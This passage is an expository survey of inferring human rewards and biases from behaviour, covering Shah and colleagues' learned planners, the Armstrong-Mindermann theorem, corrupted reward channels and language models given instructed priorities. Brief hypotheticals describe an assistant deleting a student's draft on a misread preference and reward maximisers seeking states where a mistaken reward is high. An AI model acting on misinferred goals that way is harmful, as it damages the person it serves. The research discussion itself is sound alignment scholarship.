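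A single score per option can't reproduce this table, which is a warning sign. The log-odds are about 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so they should be about 2.4 for A over C, which means 92 votes instead of 60. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. The mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, where chance alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling different people and prompts. A perfect fit wouldn't prove that attention was even, since a consistent liking for longer answers fits a single score perfectly.

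The modeller needs information beyond the answers, such as response times, to separate near-ties from hidden differences. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the answer carried only 0.0001 bits. Even 0.035 bits is very little per judgement, and response times may not mean the same thing for essays, where someone who overlooks a subtle error may answer quickly.

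### People who are still finding out what they like

So far, the person has had a fixed idea of the world and of what they enjoy. But a new subscriber to a film service may have to watch a few documentaries to discover that they prefer thrillers. If the service assumes the viewer already knew this when choosing those documentaries, it will overestimate how much they like documentaries.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a learner and a predictor. The learner acts, finds out how rewarding each action was, and adjusts, while the predictor sees only the actions. The true reward stays the same, so the setup models someone discovering their tastes rather than someone whose tastes change.

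Their first kind of learner has an average regret that approaches zero as it makes more choices. *Regret* is the total reward lost over T choices compared with taking the best action every time. The average approaches zero if regret is never more than some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is the square root of T, for example, the learner loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice.

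A predictor who only wants to identify the best action can simply predict that the learner's last action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. Acting on that prediction means repeating what the learner just did, so the predictor loses at each step what the learner lost one step earlier. The predictor has nothing to copy on the first step, but loses at most 1 there if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T).

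Suppose thrillers are worth 0.8 to the viewer, comedies 0.5 and documentaries 0.2. Over eight evenings the viewer watches a documentary, two comedies, a thriller, another comedy and three more thrillers, for a total regret of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5. A service that guesses "documentary" on the first evening and then copies the previous choice loses 0.6 on the first evening and 1.5 over the other seven. Its total of 2.1 is within the bound of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. In a task with several states, the predictor copies the learner's last action in the same state, and the number of states replaces the 1 in the bound.

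The rule works because it relies entirely on the learner's own learning. It doesn't show how much better thrillers are than the other genres, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule can do so in general. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first evening has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and the other two genres 0, but also has none if all three are worth 1/3. The predictor gets the same record either way, which was also the problem with the diner who never errs. On every evening, any estimate must therefore be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case, so the total error grows in proportion to T and the average never shrinks.

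More becomes possible if the learner converges to noisily optimal choice. This learner applies the exponential rule to their current estimates of the rewards, and the estimates approach the truth. Even after learning everything, the learner still sometimes picks a worse option, which reveals the size of their preferences, as the diner's occasional fruit did. The predictor can take the share of past choices that went to each option, p(a), and set

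R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options).

The early choices distort these shares, but their influence fades. Suppose the viewer has β = 1, spends the first 30 evenings trying each genre equally often, and then chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. The true gap between thrillers and documentaries is ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The predictor estimates it at about 1.12 after 100 evenings and 1.71 after 1,000.

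Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error, with one part for the randomness of the choices and one for the learner's mistakes. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of T and no option becomes vanishingly rare, the predictor's total error also grows no faster than that, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The predictor must know β, and the bound applies only once the learner has tried every option. The bound is loose when some options are rarely chosen, because a few more or fewer choices then change ln p(a) a lot. With several states, the predictor estimates Q instead of the reward, which avoids the ambiguity from potential shaping, and rarely visited states count for less.

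| What the predictor must get right | Learner with vanishing average regret | Learner converging to noisily optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of every preference | Proved impossible | Proved possible, under the conditions above |

The conjectures are that some method limits the total error in the choice probabilities, measured by a standard distance between distributions, to about β√T times a factor that depends on the number of options and states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that such a method would also identify the best action well.

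The proved result about the size of every preference already gives a weaker guarantee about the best action than the conjectured one. If every estimated reward is within x of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most 2x per choice. The conjectured bound would be stronger because it doesn't get worse when the learner rarely chooses some of the options. That would help the film service, since most subscribers never watch most of the catalogue.

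## Learning a person's biases from data

To fit a hyperbolic discounter or a driver who overlooks ice, the modeller has to decide in advance which bias to look for, and may choose the wrong one. Suppose the graduate student missed the deadline by underestimating the work, but an assistant blames impatience. It might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to explain why they left the kind of bias open and trained a neural network to imitate the whole planner.

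This requires some assumptions, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy fits every reward equally well. Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in all similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption, since people may well have different biases in different tasks. They also assumed either that the modeller knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

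### A planner made from a neural network

The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. It is a *differentiable planner*, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any number in the network or the reward would change the predicted actions. The computer can then adjust those numbers in small steps to better fit the demonstrator's choices.

Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a 2016 design that imitates repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. On a grid, the value of a move depends only on nearby squares, so one layer of the network can combine each square with its neighbours and the next can take the maximum over the possible moves. The weights for combining neighbours serve as the transition probabilities. The network learns these weights from data, so it can represent an overconfident demonstrator with weights that make moves succeed more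 often than they really do.

In the first procedure, the modeller trains the planner network on tasks with known rewards and then freezes it. For each remaining task, the computer adjusts the reward until the frozen planner reproduces what the demonstrator did. Reddy and colleagues used known rewards in a similar way to estimate what people believed about a game's physics, but this planner can also learn other kinds of bias.

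The second procedure needs no known rewards. The modeller simulates optimal agents, trains the network to copy them, and infers initial rewards by assuming that the demonstrator is optimal too. The computer then adjusts the network and the rewards together to better fit the demonstrator's behaviour. Since the network starts as an optimal planner and changes in small steps, it should end up imperfect but still broadly sensible.

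The strength of this assumption depends on incidental choices, such as the step size and the length of training. In a 2020 interview with Shah on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested instead penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control, and said that starting from the optimal planner was just the first idea he had tried.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

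Shah and colleagues tested both procedures on random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Each move had a chance of taking the demonstrator sideways instead of in the direction it chose. There were six kinds of demonstrator: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each kind had two versions, one that always took the action it rated best and one that followed the exponential rule.

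Every experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. The first procedure learned the planner from 7,000 with known rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The second inferred the rewards for all 8,000, but also had 7,000 simulated demonstrations from an optimal agent. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to copy either an optimal or a noisily optimal agent, and used it to infer rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator. They also tried replacing the network with an exact planner that used a smoothed form of the Bellman equation.

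They scored each inferred reward by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring the true reward the resulting policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of the table below show averages across the individual demonstrators.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
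| Network, assuming noisy optimality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from an optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning procedures beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of their advantage comes from adapting to noise. Five of the six demonstrators without noise had a systematic bias, and for this group learning the planner did hardly any better than assuming optimality. A modeller who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose the fixed assumption to match, would have averaged 85.7%, almost as good as the second procedure.

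The clearest evidence that the network learned a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the first procedure earned 98.5% for the naive discounter and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, while assuming noisy optimality earned 77.3% and 74.5%. But for the noisy overconfident demonstrator, the first procedure earned 79.2%, less than the 84.1% earned by assuming noisy optimality. Shah told Filan he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did.

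A method could also score well while inferring the wrong reward for many squares. Shah explained in the interview that the score mostly depends on finding the square with the highest reward.

### Accurate predictions from a useless reward

The researchers also tried learning the planner and rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. They then tested how well each method's planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same. For the noiseless optimal demonstrator, the results were almost the reverse of the reward scores.

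| Method | Moves predicted correctly in new grids | Share of maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned together, no optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned together from an optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The top row is possible because the prediction test uses the learned planner and the learned reward as a pair, while the reward score uses the reward alone. Suppose the invented diner prefers dessert to fruit by 0.85. A planner with β = −1, which favours worse options, and a reward that is 0.85 higher for fruit together predict dessert on 70% of evenings, as the true pair would, but an assistant that maximises this learned reward will serve fruit every evening.

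The inferred reward can be wrong in less orderly ways than a reversed sign. Shah told Filan that the pair can produce the right behaviour while the reward is basically arbitrary. An arbitrary reward should earn about zero in these grids because good and bad squares roughly balance, and the 2.6% is within one margin of error of zero. The figure is also identical for all twelve demonstrators, although they behaved differently, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained almost no information about what any of them wanted.

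The bottom row has a different explanation. Shah and colleagues caution that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. If the best square is four steps up and four to the right on an open grid, the demonstrator can start in either direction. A planner that picks between them at random will match the demonstrator's first move only half the time, but it loses no reward.

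Ties between two moves would still allow about 50% accuracy, so they probably don't account for all of the gap. The 25.7% accuracy is only a little better than the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. Another possible reason is that the exact planner's smoothed equation gives extra value to squares with many acceptable options, as the causal entropy model does, so it may rank moves differently from the demonstrator. This would affect the predictions but not the reward score, for which the researchers used a perfect planner.

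A modeller who chose among these four methods by predictive accuracy, as one would for a forecasting model, would have picked the only one that learned a useless reward. Testing on new grids didn't reveal the problem, because the wrong planner and the wrong reward still compensated for each other there.

### What the network's errors cost

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner can work better than making a wrong assumption about it, but that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner "dwarfs" this benefit. For the optimal demonstrator, learning the planner and rewards together earned 1.2 points more than using the same network with a fixed assumption of optimality. Replacing the network with the exact planner added nearly 10 more points.

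That conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise. With noise, the exact planner did much worse than both learning procedures, and for the noisily optimal demonstrator it earned only 8.7%. The paper doesn't explain why, but the network that assumed optimality did about as badly, at 8.5%. Exact planning is therefore a large advantage only if the assumption about the demonstrator is roughly right. The comparison also omits an exact planner with the correct kind of noise, which would be the strongest alternative to learning.

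Simulations by Chan and colleagues showed that even an approximate model of the right bias can help a lot. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground, in which the modeller uses what is known about human biases and learns the rest.

By the time of the interview, Shah doubted that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He still expected AI assistants to infer what people want, but mainly by asking them, reading, and checking plans with them, and only a little by watching them act. He had also come to think that the noisily optimal rule was a reasonable default, even though it treats systematic mistakes as preferences.

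### Better planners and ways to avoid them

The 2019 scores are for an early network that repeated its Bellman step only ten times. Each step passes information a short distance across the grid, and Shah thought ten steps were too few for the network to represent optimal planning exactly.

Planning networks have improved greatly since then. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) let the transition weights vary from square to square, so the network can treat a wall differently from an open square. They also trained the shallower layers directly on short routes, which made very deep networks trainable. In 35-by-35 mazes with shortest routes of 100 to 200 steps, their network reached the goal 99.99% of the time, while the original design never did. In 100-by-100 mazes with routes of 1,200 to 1,800 steps, their network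 succeeded 89% of the time.

These results remove much of the practical objection to planning with a network, at least in mazes. They don't show that such a network would infer better rewards, because Wang and colleagues trained it to copy optimal routes rather than to learn anyone's biases. A more capable network could still learn a wrong planner and a wrong reward that together fit the observed behaviour.

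In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without a planner. They collect examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, then train one network to summarise the behaviour and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary. Their method scores close to the maximum possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. They also prove that, given enough data and standard assumptions, the method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows.

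The method requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose every diner in the training data feels a pull of 1.5 towards food within reach. The network will learn to infer that someone who takes the dessert within reach on 70% of evenings prefers fruit by 0.65. It will infer the same about a new diner who takes the dessert equally often but feels no pull, and who therefore prefers dessert by 0.85. The training data must also include the true rewards, which researchers can set in a game, but they can't look up how much a real diner values each food.

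*GRAIL* (2026) addresses the easier problem of recognising which of several known goals an agent is pursuing. It first learns policies from imperfect demonstrations, so its predictions include habitual detours. With six candidate goals and only 10% of the path visible, its three versions scored between 0.42 and 0.47 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.31 for a method that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

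A recent study of real people takes the middle ground that Shah and colleagues recommended. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that people have limited foresight but estimate from data how far ahead people look in each situation. They train several policies that share one reward function but sum its rewards over different numbers of steps. A second network learns how to weight these policies in each state.

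They tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. In episodes held back from training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions correctly, up from 54.9% for a standard IRL method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, up from 62.9%. The inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's, so the gain seems to come from a better model of how people act rather than a different account of what they want. Some of the gain could also come just from having several policies to combine.

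### Language models with instructed priorities

Researchers can tell a language model what to value, but they can't assign a reward to a person. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) 24 written sets of priorities, such as caring only about the model's own payoff or only about the environment.

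The models then played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round a player received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that benefited the pair but cost the player. In the collective-risk game, it was a contribution that helped to prevent a possible loss. In the common-pool game, it was how much effort the player put into extracting a shared resource that could run out. Each game had 500 scenarios with different stakes, payoffs and partners.

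Abels and colleagues used the utility function

U = (1/10) × {m × [(1 − a) × own + a × other's] − q × |own − other's| + v × environment}.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight given to the partner's payoff, q is the dislike of inequality and v is the weight on the environment. A negative q means that the player likes inequality. The researchers required m + |q| + v = 1, because they couldn't distinguish the overall scale of the weights from β using choices alone.

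For the planner, they mixed two versions of the noisily optimal rule, one that considers all remaining rounds and one that considers only the present round:

P(x) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_all(x) + ω × P_one(x)] + ε / 11.

P(x) is the probability of choosing the number x, ω is the chance of looking only one round ahead, and ε is the chance of picking one of the 11 numbers at random. Two other parameters are a discount on later rounds and a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous choice. The researchers used Bayes' rule to fit the priorities and the planner together. Their starting probabilities favour good planning, much as the optimal start did for Shah and colleagues.

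Abels and colleagues fitted this model on three-quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, rotating until they had tested every scenario. The joint model generally predicted better than a near-perfect planner that followed the instructed priorities. It also predicted better in every game, though by a smaller margin, than a model that kept the instructed priorities and fitted all the planner's parameters. The second comparison is more informative, because the near-perfect planner assigns almost no probability to any choice except the one it ranks highest, so its score drops sharply whenever a person chooses differently. Fitting priorities while assuming near-perfect planning also gave worse predictions than the joint model on most measures.

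The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game. Extreme instructions were easy to tell apart. The inferred share of the weight on money that went to the partner's payoff averaged 0.05 when the instructions set it to zero and 0.93 when they set it to one. Intermediate priorities were harder to recover. For intended weights on money of one-third and one-half, the average estimates were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.48.

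An instructed priority is only a partial check, because the language model may not act on it. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the true reward was an input to the program that produced the behaviour. Abels and colleagues instead wrote the priorities in ordinary language and assigned the numbers themselves. One instruction told the model to give "particularly strong consideration" to the environment, where the intended weights were one-half each for the environment and money. A model that gave the environment more than half would be following the instruction but would not match the intended weights. Abels and colleagues tried only one wording of each instruction.

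A mismatch between intended and estimated weights can be hard to interpret. The purely environmental instruction had an intended weight of 1 on the environment, and the average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The language models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game. Or their choices may not have distinguished concern for the environment from self-interest, because extracting less can also raise a player's own earnings by reducing crowding. The assumed planner could also be wrong.

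A model can predict people's choices well and still explain them wrongly. Models fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the near-perfect planner with the instructed priorities. But the researchers transferred the inferred priorities and the planner's parameters together, so errors in one could compensate for errors in the other. Abels and colleagues accept that when both are fitted jointly, different combinations can explain the same choices. For instance, a low contribution could mean that the player cares little about the partner, looks only one round ahead or discounts later rounds.

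## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Every method of inferring a goal so far has needed help from outside the record of choices, such as a list of possible biases, tasks with known rewards or a planner that starts out near optimal. More data and faster computers may not remove this need. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano assumed unlimited data and computing power, in the form of a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations and a computer that never runs out of time. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this easy version of the problem wide open.

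The table already predicts everything the person will do, so greater accuracy can't help. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of which entries are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair" and doubts that it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. A simple model of errors is roughly right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally, but not for designing a city or running a company.

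### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann stated this worry as a theorem and proved it. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

The planner in this proof ignores the reward, but planners that use it also leave plenty of freedom. In a simplified version of the example, the invented diner always eats dessert at the table and always orders fruit a day ahead. There are two states and two actions, and all five pairs below produce exactly this behaviour.

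| Pair | How the planner chooses | Reward at the table (dessert, fruit) | Reward when ordering ahead (dessert, fruit) | The diner's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Dessert at the table and fruit ahead, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| Greedy | Takes the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | None |
| Reversed greedy | Takes the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Every choice |
| Pull | Adds 1.5 to food within reach, then takes the higher total | 0, 0.65 | 0, 0.65 | Dessert at the table |
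| Reversed pull | Flips the sign of each reward, then does the same as the pull planner | 0, −0.65 | 0, −0.65 | Fruit ordered ahead |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the top three *degenerate*. The greedy pair, for instance, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the diner did and 0 to everything else. An assistant that maximised the reward would behave differently under each pair. It could serve anything under the indifferent pair, would copy the diner under the greedy pair, and would always do the opposite of what the diner did under the reversed greedy pair. It would always serve fruit under the pull pair and always dessert under the reversed pull pair.

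Watching the diner in more situations can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it can't remove this one, because each kind of degenerate pair can fit any new behaviour. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, since all five pairs give the observed choices a probability of 1. To compute how probable the behaviour is under a given reward, the modeller first needs a probability for each planner, and can't get one from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is don't by themselves imply what ought to be.

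The same gap exists in Xing's model of how people compare chatbot answers, in which choices depend on a default and on attention as well as on reward. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 55% of the time, which is 0.20 in log-odds. A modeller who assumes that B is better by 3 can still fit this exactly by setting attention to 1 and the default to 3.20 in favour of A. Xing proves that suitable defaults exist for any rewards and any levels of attention, so collecting more choices of the same kind can't show which rewards are right.

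### How much a wrong guess can cost

A system that doesn't know the reward might try to play safe, but a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well this can work. The theorem applies to a robot whose reward readings may be wrong in arbitrary ways. If the readings are high whenever the robot stands in the shower, it can't tell whether standing there is good or the shower distorts the readings. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same result to a system that sees a person's policy instead of a distorted reward.

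Suppose the system's policy earns a total of G under some reward R, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m. Its regret is M − G. If the reward is reversed, every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the policy earns −G, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. If R is the reward for which this gap is largest, then every policy has at least half of the maximum regret under either R or its reverse.

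For example, suppose a diner values one of two foods at 1 and the other at −1, and an assistant doesn't know which is which. If it serves one of them, say dessert, its regret is either 0 or 2. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever food the diner prefers, which is half the maximum. No policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't make the reversed reward likely. Most people would use what they already believe about diners to dismiss the idea that a diner hates everything they choose, but the theorem is about a system that has no such beliefs.

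### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. To test whether this preference would work here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its *description length* (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour takes a program of 1,000,000 bits. With 50 more bits to apply the planner to the reward, the program outputs the person's policy. With another 50 bits to wrap this policy in an indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero, it outputs the indifferent pair. The indifferent pair therefore takes at most 1,000,100 bits, whatever the simplest pair is. The greedy and reversed greedy pairs need only slightly different wrapping,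 so all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair.

A similar argument applies to reversal. A short piece of code can reverse any pair, and running it again restores the original, so neither pair needs a much longer description than the other. The pull pair and its reverse are therefore about equally simple, but one would lead us to recommend fruit and the other dessert.

These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "reasonable" languages, meaning those that need little code for operations such as applying a planner or flipping a sign. Most ordinary languages meet this condition, but researchers have not agreed on a general definition of a reasonable language.

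A pair can also be close to the simplest and still be much less probable than it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair only ten bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. Strictly preferring simpler pairs could therefore still identify the sensible one if it were the shortest, even by a small margin. This might happen if the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked by running a sensible planner on a sensible reward.

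Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, but give only qualitative arguments for this. One is that the sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to include how much of each price was due to the digits, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

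This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but so is the policy, which already contains all those distorted prices. The question is whether labelling the distortion a bias takes further information, and disagreement between people is evidence that it does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds when they heard an argument. If many ways of dividing behaviour into values and mistakes seem reasonable to somebody, picking out one of them takes extra information.

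Their last argument is that people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple rule for making this division, without success. They call this indicative but not a proof, which seems right, since a short rule could exist that nobody has found.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most people who suggest such rules are trying to get around the theorem and have no independent reason for them.

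### Assuming that people are close to optimal

To choose between pairs that predict the same behaviour, the modeller has to add a normative assumption. In the post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong argues that such an assumption is part of the definition of the reward, not a way to discover a reward that already exists. One reader objected that this takes for granted that there are no independent facts about what is good. A modeller who believes in such facts could regard the normative assumption as a claim that might be false.

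Modellers most often assume that people are close to optimal, and one of Shah and colleagues' learned planners started from this assumption. It excludes the reversed greedy pair, under which the diner gets every choice wrong. But it also favours the greedy pair over the pull pair, because none of the diner's behaviour is a mistake under the greedy pair, while half of it is under the pull pair. To avoid this, the modeller must also restrict the reward, for instance by requiring dessert to be worth the same at the table as a day ahead. That requirement is wrong if the diner's tastes really change.

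A restriction can also produce a unique answer that isn't sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists fix the reward of one action in every state, which leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are free probabilities in the policy. Suppose we do this for the original diner, who chose dessert on 70% of evenings at the table and in 34% of advance orders. If fruit is worth 0 in both states and the diner is noisily optimal with β = 1, dessert must be worth 0.85 at the table and −0.66 a day ahead. This answer treats all of the temptation of food within reach as a change in taste.

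The assumption that people act near-optimally is most convincing when it is used only to settle the direction of someone's goals. In the comments on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah's 2018 survey of replies to the theorem, a reader imagines two people running businesses. One tries to make a profit, while the other tries to lose money and always fails. The reader doubts that anyone could tell them apart. Shah answers that the second description is unbelievable, given a strong prior belief that people pursue what they want. That belief is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which of an ordinary business owner's decisions are mistakes.

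Assuming that errors are rare is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which at most two states give false reward readings and the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out where the true reward is highest. With ten suspect states, the agent can still lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1, because it settles in the state that looks best, and that state's reading may be false. An assistant that maximises an inferred reward runs a similar risk, because it seeks out situations where that reward is highest, including any where it is too high by mistake.

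The noisily optimal version is also hard for people to follow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose strongest guarantees rely on it, point out that a person could follow the rule perfectly only if they knew the exact value of every action.

### Using tasks with a known goal

The Lunar Lander study used a known goal to estimate what players believed about the game's physics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives another example, in which a server in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is known, the server's choices identify the server's beliefs, provided the form of those beliefs is suitably restricted.

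This adds two normative assumptions. The person must really be pursuing the goal the modeller has assigned and, if the modeller wants to use the result elsewhere, must make the same kinds of mistake in other tasks. Shah and colleagues had to make the second assumption even for simulated demonstrators.

An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how a modeller can assign someone the wrong goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so both players show their cards and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call. A modeller who assumes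 that poker players want money would infer that Alice judges hands by the cards, and could be wrong about both her goal and her beliefs.

If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read its code. If the program computes the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, its goal is presumably to win money. If it reads Bob's behaviour and calls when the odds are bad, its goal is presumably for him to win. The theorem doesn't rule out this method, because it uses more than behaviour. However, the method assumes that variables with names like "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. A human brain has no such labels, so a researcher would have to decide which activity represents a goal and which represents a belief.

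### Relying on shared judgements of error

People often agree about which of one another's choices are mistakes. Almost everybody regards anchoring as a bias. For example, when people pay more for chocolate because of the digits in a social security number, hardly anyone thinks they value doing so. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. A modeller could try to give a system the same assumptions.

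Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* gives as an example the assumption that people's expressions of regret show what they want. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy when they get the sword and unhappy when they get the phone. A system with no normative assumptions treats these remarks as just more actions, so it cannot rule out that the person wants the phone but enjoys complaining about it. If the system assumes that regret is sincere, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword.

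One odd explanation remains, which is that the person may want the sword and want to hide this, but be so bad at achieving their aims that they blurt out the truth. If the person also goes to some trouble to get the sword, this explanation requires a planner that is competent at getting swords and hopeless at lying, which takes more code than one that is competent at both. A preference for simplicity can therefore help rule out explanations that a normative assumption leaves open.

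Expressions of regret aren't always sincere, so the modeller would need to specify when to trust them. A long list of exceptions would remove the benefit of simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people whether their regret was genuine in various situations, but this assumes that they answer correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that even the order of questions can change how they describe their values.

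A related proposal came up in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, another of Shah's posts. The system would first ask people how they want to live while they work out what they value, and then learn only from lives of that kind. Shah says this assumes that anything people do could be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thinks this is better than most such assumptions but could still fail. For example, people might say they want to be free from an AI's influence when they would be better off hearing its arguments.

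Shared judgements are also least reliable where people have no experience. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong argues that in extreme, unprecedented situations, what people choose, what they say they prefer and what they regret could all conflict. Asking which of these to follow would then be the wrong question, because they would not agree with any deeper measure of what people value either.

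### Using relations among values

A system could infer some of a person's values from their other values, rather than inferring every value from behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the fact that people care about far more than their actions can show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that this person would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

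The proposal represents the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake. An impact is the change that the person expects o to make to the chance of another outcome, multiplied by how much that other outcome matters to them. Suppose that someone named Miriam would give up 100 units to avoid the flu, and believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccination is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her. If she believed that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. An ordinary IRL method that sees her get the vaccine might instead infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would have no way to conclude that she wants to avoid the flu.

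A system can extend what it has learned about people to new situations by assuming that they value the means to their ends in proportion to how well they think those means work. The assumption fails when someone values their health and knows that exercise would improve it, but still has no desire to exercise. The system would then overestimate how much they value exercise, or underestimate how much they value their health.

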